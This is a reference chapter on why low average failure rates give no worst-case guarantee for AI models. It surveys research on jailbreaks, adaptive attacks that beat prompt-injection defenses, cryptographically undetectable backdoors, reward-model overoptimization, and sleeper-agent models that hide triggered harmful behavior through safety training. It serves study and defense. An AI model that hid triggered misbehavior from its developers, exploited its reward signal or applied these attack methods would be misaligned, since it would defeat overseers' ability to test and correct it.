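Let P be the distribution of prompts that a chooser sends. Suppose P gives no prompt more than 2ᵏ times the probability it has under D. Then

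violation rate under P = Σ P(x)p(x) ≤ Σ 2ᵏD(x)p(x) = 2ᵏr.

Choosing inputs with k bits of selection can raise the violation rate by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. This is the limiting case of a lemma that Mansour and colleagues prove for a family of ways to measure the difference between two distributions.

Sampling n prompts from D and keeping the worst one makes no prompt more than n times as likely as before, so it applies at most log₂ n bits of selection. The probability that the n samples include a violation is therefore at most nr, and adding up their individual probabilities gives the same limit. The table applies this bound to a model with a violation rate of one in a billion.

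| How the chooser gets a prompt | Bits of selection | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one at random from D | 0 | One in a billion |
| Keeps the worst of 1,000 draws | 10 | One in a million |
| Keeps the worst of a million draws | 20 | 0.1% |
| Keeps the worst of a billion draws | 30 | None |
| Freely chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 312 | None |

The last row assumes that D makes every string of 20 tokens equally likely, so fixing one string takes 20 × log₂ 50,000 bits. Ordinary prose is more predictable, so fixing a sentence takes fewer bits. But if each token had a one in ten chance given the tokens before it, fixing only nine tokens would take about 30 bits.

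More testing gives only limited protection against chosen inputs. If a test of n prompts finds no violations, it supports an upper limit on r of about 3/n. Multiplying that limit by the selection factor 2ᵏ gives 1 when 2ᵏ = n/3, at which point the limit rules nothing out. Three billion trials without a violation offer some protection against an opponent who draws fewer than a billion prompts at random, but an opponent who knows what to look for can exceed that amount of selection by writing one sentence.

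Once 2ᵏr reaches 1, the average no longer rules out any violation rate on chosen prompts, but this doesn't show that a bad prompt exists. Of the two models compared at the start of this reference, model A keeps its 0.1% rate whoever chooses the prompts, while ten bits of selection can raise model B's rate to 100%. Mansour and colleagues prove that their bounds are nearly tight by constructing a distribution that favors exactly the inputs a model gets wrong, which a real chooser would first have to identify.

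A prompt can be unusual without having been selected. Almost any long message has a tiny probability under D, yet r still describes the risk for a user whose messages come from D. The bits measure how much a procedure for producing prompts differs from D. A poet's choice of wording can add hundreds of bits without making a violation any more likely.

The violation rate can still be bounded when a few ratios between P and D are extreme. If S is the average of P(x)/D(x) over the prompts the chooser sends, another case of the lemma limits the violation rate to √(Sr). For a rate of one in a billion and S = 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, a thousand times higher than the limit of one in a million that holds when no ratio exceeds 1,000. There is no limit for kinds of prompts that D never contains.

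Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, used the same inequality to design an agent called a "quantilizer", which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks ordinary actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm not covered by the goal rises at most 1/q-fold. With q = 0.1%, a catastrophe that ordinary actions cause once in a billion times would occur at most once in a million. Limiting how hard the agent searches also limits how well it performs. A quantilizer does about as well as an agent that searches freely but has to describe its plan in roughly log₂(1/q) bits.

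### Errors close to ordinary inputs

Geometry can sometimes show that bad inputs lie close to ordinary ones. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial task in which the right answer is always clear. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two spheres with the same center, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A network has to classify which sphere the point is on.

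A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres and made no errors on 20 million more. A search for errors started from random points and moved along the sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

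Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a round cap around a pole. But to cover even 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach nearly to the equator.

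Ford, Gilmer and colleagues applied similar reasoning to photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a correctly classified image and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the original. For a small color image with 3,072 pixel values and σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. An error rate of 1% on such copies implies an error at a distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

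Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but the formula predicted their nearest errors fairly well. With noise of σ = 0.08, a classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. Without assuming anything about the boundary, Ford and colleagues could prove a limit only for noisy images, at least half of which lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error.

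In both settings, the limit on the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls.

| Error rate | Limit on average distance, 500-dimensional sphere | Limit on median distance, noisy images with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.60 |

If errors become ten million times rarer, the nearest one can be at most 2.6 times as far away. If these results applied to language models, reducing the violation rate would be a very slow way to get rid of nearby bad prompts.

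The theorems require that errors exist. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no errors for a search to find. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points and had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range. Ordinary training can also make the worst case worse while improving the average. In another run, the researchers started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

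A given error rate also limits robustness less on real images than on spheres. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it could in principle have been much more robust without becoming more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

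For prompts, the natural distance is the number of tokens changed. If tokens were independent, McDiarmid's inequality would give a similar limit. If prompts have N tokens and the bad ones have total probability μ, a random prompt would be on average at most √(N ln(1/μ)/2) changes away from a bad one. For N = 1,000 and μ of one in a billion, that is 102 changes. But tokens in real prompts depend heavily on one another, and rewriting a tenth of a prompt is not a small change. The geometric results therefore give a reason to expect bad inputs near good ones in some high-dimensional problems, but they don't establish this for language.

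### When a prompt can amplify a rare behavior

For language models, the best-known theorem comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They score every sentence for some behavior, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ask how low a prompt can push the expected score of the model's next sentence. They write the probability that the unprompted model assigns to any text as a mixture,

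P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component. The theorem has three conditions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After every possible prompt, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a fixed negative number.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. However many sentences one has already drawn from P₋, the next one is expected to favor P₋ over P₊ by more than β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

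Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. A sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β, so a few such sentences can outweigh a tiny α. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, about five sentences are enough if α is one in a billion, and about nine if α is one in a billion billion.

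The theorem is consistent with the bound on selection. Since P is at least αP₋ everywhere, no text is more than 1/α times as likely under P₋ as under P. If ordinary prompts came from P, drawing one from P₋ instead would take at most log₂(1/α) bits of selection, or 30 bits when α is one in a billion. Under the general bound, 30 bits of selection could raise a violation rate of one in a billion to any level. In the kind of model Wolf and colleagues describe, about that much selection does bring out the bad behavior.

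The paper's abstract could suggest a broader result. It says that, within the limits of the framework, prompts can trigger any behavior that has a finite probability, "with probability that increases with the length of the prompt". Those limits matter a great deal, because the theorem doesn't apply to a model with no component that stays bad. Model A is one example, since it has the same small risk after every prompt. Another is a model that very occasionally insults a user and always apologizes in the next sentence.

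In the comments on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, one participant cited the theorem as proof that a prompt can raise the probability of any possible behavior arbitrarily close to 1. The participant correctly retracted this after rereading the paper. The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can lower the model's expected score to about γ. If γ is −0.2, 60% of the prompted model's sentences might score −1 and the other 40% might score +1. The theorem implies near-certain bad behavior only when γ is close to −1.

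The theorem's prompt consists of text typical of the bad component, and the model then writes a new sentence. So another participant also misread the theorem when they objected that it shows only that a model can repeat something it has already said. The objection does raise a practical difficulty, because the proof samples its prompt from P₋ and nobody can extract P₋ from a real model. As a substitute, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a fairly small open model, to be disagreeable and fed sentences from the copy to the original. The original began to behave badly after roughly three sentences.

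That experiment shows that suitable prompts can be easy to find for someone who has the model's weights. It tested mild behaviors such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, so it provides little evidence about whether a model has a component that would persistently explain how to make nerve agents. If a model does have one, common safeguards only lengthen the required prompt. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best adds ln(1000)/β sentences, or 1.4 when β is 5. Under further assumptions, a fixed set of safety instructions adds a number of sentences proportional to the length of the instructions. The estimate of β was about five times smaller before safety training, which suggests that this training makes the bad component rarer but also easier to single out.

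Other impossibility theorems depend on stronger assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) proves that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but it assumes an adversary who can find prompts that shift the model's output distribution toward harmful answers by up to a fixed amount. Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can find such prompts. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) relies on real-analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere connected to it. A model with fixed parameters therefore cannot exactly meet one requirement throughout a region of harmful inputs and a conflicting one throughout a region of benign inputs. This doesn't rule out a model that comes extremely close to meeting both.

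### Failures that no efficient test can find

A model can also have bad inputs everywhere that no practical search can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, but the bank will test the classifier before using it.

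The first construction uses digital signatures. The company keeps a secret key that can produce a valid signature for any message. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The company adds a small checking procedure to an ordinary classifier. The procedure treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the decision stands.

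Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the honest and altered classifiers differ. This holds even if the algorithm can read the altered classifier's code, although someone reading the code might notice the signature checker. Seeing valid signatures for some applications doesn't help anyone forge one for another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

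The altered classifier's error rate on ordinary applications is practically the same as the honest one's, and an efficient red team would find nothing new wrong with it. Yet any application can be changed slightly to get the opposite decision. The company can find such a change immediately with its key, while anyone without the key would need an astronomical number of attempts. Critics of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues had distinguished between whether a bad input exists and how hard it is to find, but in this case one party can find bad inputs easily.

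A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who inspect the weights. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer is random. The dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, the company triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can copy the pattern.

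*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the strengths of the two constructions. Even people who can see the weights can't detect its backdoors, and nobody can copy them from examples. The method works with any training procedure, as long as the honest version also ends by obfuscating the network, which means scrambling its code so that nobody can understand it. The paper extends the idea to language models with techniques for hiding messages in text. Language model developers don't normally obfuscate their models, so the result shows what a dishonest developer could do under unusual conditions.

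These results all concern a developer who plants a backdoor on purpose, and they don't suggest that ordinary training produces one by accident. They show that a model can have bad inputs everywhere even if it behaves well on average and no efficient search finds one. Passing both tests therefore can't prove that a model has no bad inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defense that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the classifier's answers, so that similar inputs get similar results. This neutralizes any backdoor that changes inputs by much less than the noise does. The user therefore needs to know roughly how large those changes are, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Further training may not help, since they also show how to build a network that computes the same function as the original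 and doesn't change under gradient descent.

Another defense compares several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a way to combine k models so that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most the average risk of the safest s of them, though the combined system sometimes declines to answer. A backdoor in one model does no harm if enough of the others are safe on the same prompt. According to the paper, the method is less effective against jailbreaks, since some prompts work on many models.

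### Assumptions that would connect the average to the worst case

We could infer more about chosen inputs from an average if elicitation probabilities changed smoothly between similar prompts. Suppose changing one token never changes p(x) by more than 0.1. If a prompt had p(x) = 1, every prompt within five token changes of it would have a probability of at least 0.5. A low enough average violation rate would then rule out such a prompt, because its neighbors would produce too many violations for the average to be that low.

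The violation rate has to be extremely low to rule out a bad prompt, unless that prompt's neighbors are common. Among all 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000, only about 5 in 10⁶⁷ are within five token changes of a given string. If every string were equally likely, ruling out one bad prompt would require a violation rate below 2.5 in 10⁶⁷. Smoothness is therefore useful mainly for chosen prompts that resemble many of the prompts people send.

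Language models don't appear to be very smooth, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can make a harmful answer far more likely. Some direct evidence about small changes to attacks comes from work on SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. For the two types of attack it examines, the success rate falls exponentially as the number of changes grows, without suddenly dropping to zero. So some attacks still work after small changes, but these measurements start from attacks that researchers already have and don't cover prompts that no one has found.

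The other hopeful assumption is that the model has learned a simple rule. Suppose it sorts prompts into categories and produces violations on either every prompt in a category or none. If every category makes up at least one in 10,000 prompts in D, a violation rate below one in 10,000 means that the model is safe on every prompt in every category, so the average rate gives a worst-case guarantee.

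The argument from categories works only if every possible flaw affects a substantial share of ordinary prompts. Simplicity alone does not guarantee this, because a simple rule can have extremely rare exceptions. The network with the ellipsoid boundary was simple and had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet most of its 500 numbers were wrong. A signature checker is also fairly simple (Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can implement one), yet it changes the classifier's answer on a vanishingly small share of inputs.

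Jailbreaks that merely translate a request or put it in the past tense are evidence against this for language models. Developers could try to impose a simple rule from outside instead. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a boundary between safe and unsafe internal states and steers a model's answers toward the safe side, but explicitly offers no worst-case guarantee. A finite set of examples can't cover every state the model might reach, and later layers can still turn a state that looks safe into unsafe text.

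## What experiments show when inputs are chosen against well-behaved systems

Researchers have measured how well systems with low failure rates hold up against chosen inputs, because mathematics alone can't determine this. They take a system that does very well on ordinary inputs, search for inputs that make it fail, and compare its performance on the two. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 used systems that are now old, but later work has extended several of these experiments.

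### A story filter that missed almost nothing

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood Research's attempt to make one kind of failure as rare as possible. The system reads three sentences of a story and is meant to add a fourth in which nobody gets hurt. One language model writes candidate sentences. A second model, the classifier, scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for injury, and the system discards any that score above a threshold. A failure is an injury that the classifier lets through.

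The team set the threshold at about 0.002, strict enough that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little harm because the system could try again. Human raters comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one about half the time, as they would if filtering made no difference to quality. Christiano, who proposed the project, had hoped models could keep this kind of wide margin around catastrophic actions.

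To measure how often the classifier failed on ordinary inputs, the team collected 100,033 new story snippets. Human labelers marked 2,447 of them as injurious, and the classifier missed two of those. By the Clopper-Pearson method, its miss rate was below about 0.26% with 95% confidence.

The team also paid contractors to write injurious snippets that the classifier would accept. Some worked unaided, while others used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. Over three rounds, the team trained the classifier on the unaided examples, paraphrases of them by another language model, and examples written with the tool. The team then repeated both measurements.

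| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure took twice as long, but results on the ordinary test did not reflect the change. The same test had also not shown that a contractor could beat the original classifier in 13 minutes. The tool accepted a snippet once its score fell below 0.05, a looser limit than the final filter's, so beating the final filter may take longer than these times suggest.

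The contractors' later examples were also milder. One of the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But members of the research team, using their own methods, still got explicit injuries past the trained classifier. Examples that got past the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining flaws had been there from the start.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

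Limited ability could explain the failures of the classifier, which was a small model, but it is a less plausible explanation for failures of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see its response, but could not read the network's weights. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

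The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers added a rule that prevented this and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It lost to human amateurs because it had learned almost nothing about Go except how to exploit this flaw.

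As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited the weakness. Once it was public, people could exploit it without a computer. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server after studying the adversary's games. More computation per move helped KataGo only partly, and the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

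KataGo learned by playing itself, so it faced an opponent trying to beat it throughout training, but this did not expose the flaw. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that a program has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the repaired program, it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other, more ambitious repairs. Each attacker in the table had trained against the version it faced or a closely related one.

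| Version of the program | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| After practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| After more practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Built on a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round repair, the researchers alternately trained an attacker against the current defender and a defender against the current attacker. Given enough time per move, the final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it still lost to new variants of the ring attack. Human players find these variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but the program had apparently learned to stop each one separately.

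The repairs did increase the compute needed for attacks. One new attacker, which used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute, since the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, though a defender would first have to find those attacks.

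### Reward models that mislead when optimized

In both experiments so far, someone outside the system chose the inputs. Ordinary training can also select inputs against a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. When developers use these predictions to train a language model, the training tends to find any unusual kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then selected answers by their proxy scores and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

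One selection method, best-of-n, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves the model's answers from their original distribution with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average version of the bits of selection discussed earlier. With natural logarithms, it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the average gold score follows the curve

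R(d) = d(α − βd),

where a score of zero is the original model's average. The number α gives the initial benefit from selection, while β governs how fast that benefit erodes. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the best result comes from picking the proxy's top answer out of about 1,400. Picking from more answers than that raises the proxy score but lowers the judge's score. With about 200 billion answers, the winner would be no better on average than an answer picked at random.

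The researchers settled on this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, a slightly different curve fit:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The peak here is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The decline is more gradual as a function of d, but reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from where it started.

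Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn from normal answers that longer ones are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy's scores would not explain the decline. If the true scores follow a bell curve, and the errors are independent of them and either follow a bell curve or stay very small, selecting for a high proxy score should keep raising the true score, but by less than the proxy predicts.

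Average accuracy was informative here, unlike Redwood's ordinary test. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and proxies trained on more labels generally held up better. The researchers also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on ordinary pairs hold up equally well when selecting from 1,000 answers, whether they reached that error through size or data. Accuracy on ordinary answers may therefore help predict how much selection a proxy can withstand, but it doesn't make unlimited selection safe.

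Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Their judge had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

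### Language model defenses that worked only on old attacks

By 2025, researchers had published many defenses for language models and reported that almost no attacks got through. Some target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other material that a model reads while working for someone else. The researchers had mostly tested their defenses on fixed lists of attacks, or with general search programs not adapted to the defense.

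In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 of these defenses with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to each defense. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score how close each comes to success, and use the most promising ones to propose more. One version trains a language model to write better attacks, another mutates and recombines successful text, and a third uses the target model's gradients to choose changes to the input. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defenses by hand.

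The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

- Two defenses reword or rearrange the model's instructions so that it pays more attention to what the user wants. A standard set of injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injections. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, and an adaptive search raised it to 96%.
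- Four defenses use a separate filter to flag suspicious text. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attack that ignored this defense succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

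The original figures were accurate averages over the attacks the defenses' developers had tried. But those attacks came from a list that predated the defenses, and some of the defenses had been trained on similar attacks. An attacker who can see that an attempt has failed will stop using that list. KataGo's first repair failed in the same way. It had a perfect record against the old adversary but did poorly after that adversary was trained further.

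Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, for some filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it took, so a success rate above 90% doesn't mean that a casual user could have done the same. They also think filters are worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. In the cases where they compared human contestants with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one of the hundreds of contestants always found a successful attack.

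### Whether larger and more capable models narrow the gap

These systems might all have failed because they were too small or had learned too little, in which case progress in AI would gradually solve the problem. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the effect of size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, and then used search programs to find short strings of tokens that would change the answer when added to the end of the text.

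Size alone didn't consistently make models harder to attack. On movie reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. Accuracy on ordinary emails was close to perfect at every size, with even the smallest Pythia model classifying 98% correctly, so it can't be used to tell which size is safer.

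Adversarial training helped much more. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. Larger models also better resisted attacks that inserted the string slightly earlier in the text than the training attacks had, but no model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders needed. When a defender doubled the compute it used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its 2% success rate with less than twice its own previous compute. Attackers therefore gained if both sides doubled their compute, at every model size tested. Their advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The study tested mainly classifiers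 with one defense, so this projection goes well beyond the data.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. They removed the attackers' safety training so that these models would cooperate, and gave each attacker up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. To compare the general ability of attackers and targets, they used each model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

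More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. To combine these effects, the researchers converted each test score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's value minus the target's. The attack success rate A then roughly followed

ln(A/(1 − A)) = kδ + b.

For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79, so an attacker facing a target of equal ability would succeed on about 31% of requests. The researchers assumed that a human expert would score 89.8% on the test. The formula predicts that this expert would succeed about 7% of the time against a model that scored 96%.

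If this holds, people with fixed abilities will find new models harder and harder to jailbreak. But the formula depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target, so it also implies that a model in use becomes easier to break each time someone releases a more capable model that can be used as an attacker. Safety training can also outweigh general ability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their test scores predicted, though later Llama models lost this advantage.

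The Go results are the clearest reason to doubt that capability alone protects a system. The ring adversary was weaker than a human amateur by any general measure of skill, yet it beat a superhuman program because it had trained specifically against that program. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover weak models trained to attack. Their attackers used general knowledge and made a limited number of attempts. This reasonably represents a person at a keyboard, but not someone with a computing cluster and months to work.

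The newest evidence concerns ordinary reliability, with no one attacking the models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout. They asked 18 recent models each question six times and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

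| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Newer versions improved on both measures. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try error rate fell by about a third, and the share of families with at least one wrong answer fell by more than half. Longer reasoning also made models more consistent, though it helped much less with pictures than with text.

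These results also show how failures are spread across prompts. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct only 70% of the time. If the model instead got each question either always right or always wrong, the figure would be about 91%, close to the actual result. Its failures resemble those of model B, which always fails on a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

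When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family, usually only one question caused them, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Testing one of those three would not have revealed the problem with the fourth. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version. Such shared weaknesses would let an attacker reuse a prompt on other models.

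Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so the error rates they report are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. They did not search for questions that the models in the table would fail, and most of those models came out after they had finished writing. Their exam tests ability and contains no harmful requests. The results are evidence that models with better averages are now also more consistent on close variants, but they do not measure how the models would do against someone looking for their worst input.

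### Models built to misbehave on a trigger

The failures of the Go programs, the classifier and the attacked language models are all benign in Christiano's sense, because each was a blunder or was caused by an outsider. They show that training often leaves gaps, but not how often it produces a model that works competently against its developers.

To study something closer to a malign failure, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models in 2024 to pursue a harmful objective when a particular trigger appeared in the input and to behave well otherwise. They called these models sleeper agents. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the harmful behavior could survive standard safety training, including training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Any violation rate measured on prompts without the trigger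 would be low.

In some cases, adversarial training made sleeper agents better at recognizing their triggers, so they hid the unsafe behavior better. This could happen if the search finds inputs that resemble the trigger, and training on them teaches the model to respond only to the real one. Redwood's contractors could see every injury they got past the classifier, and training on those examples made further injuries harder to find. With a sleeper agent, the same procedure can make the search look more successful even though the real trigger still works.

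Because the researchers planted the behavior, the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would create it. A malign failure that arose naturally might be easier to remove than a planted one, or harder, since its trigger could be a broad situation such as a real chance to escape supervision.

The reward model experiments come closest to having the model itself do the selecting, because reinforcement learning shifts the model toward answers that exploit the proxy. But Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might break down for models that could. A curve fitted to unintentional errors could badly underestimate how much a model that understands the proxy would exploit it.

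Kaur found that most red-team reports omit the chance that a search succeeds against a model with a known flaw. A laboratory could estimate this chance with sleeper agents by planting several kinds of triggers, having a red team that doesn't know them search for the harmful behavior, and recording how often the team succeeds. Applying that rate to flaws that arise on their own would require some reason to think that they are as hard to find as planted ones.

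## Whether a worst-case guarantee can be obtained for a language model

Any proof of a worst-case guarantee establishes a particular property for a particular set of inputs, and it requires computation. Nobody has proved that a large language model will never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. The existing proofs cover much smaller sets of inputs, or apply to a filter or other software around the model.

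### From image classifiers to prompts

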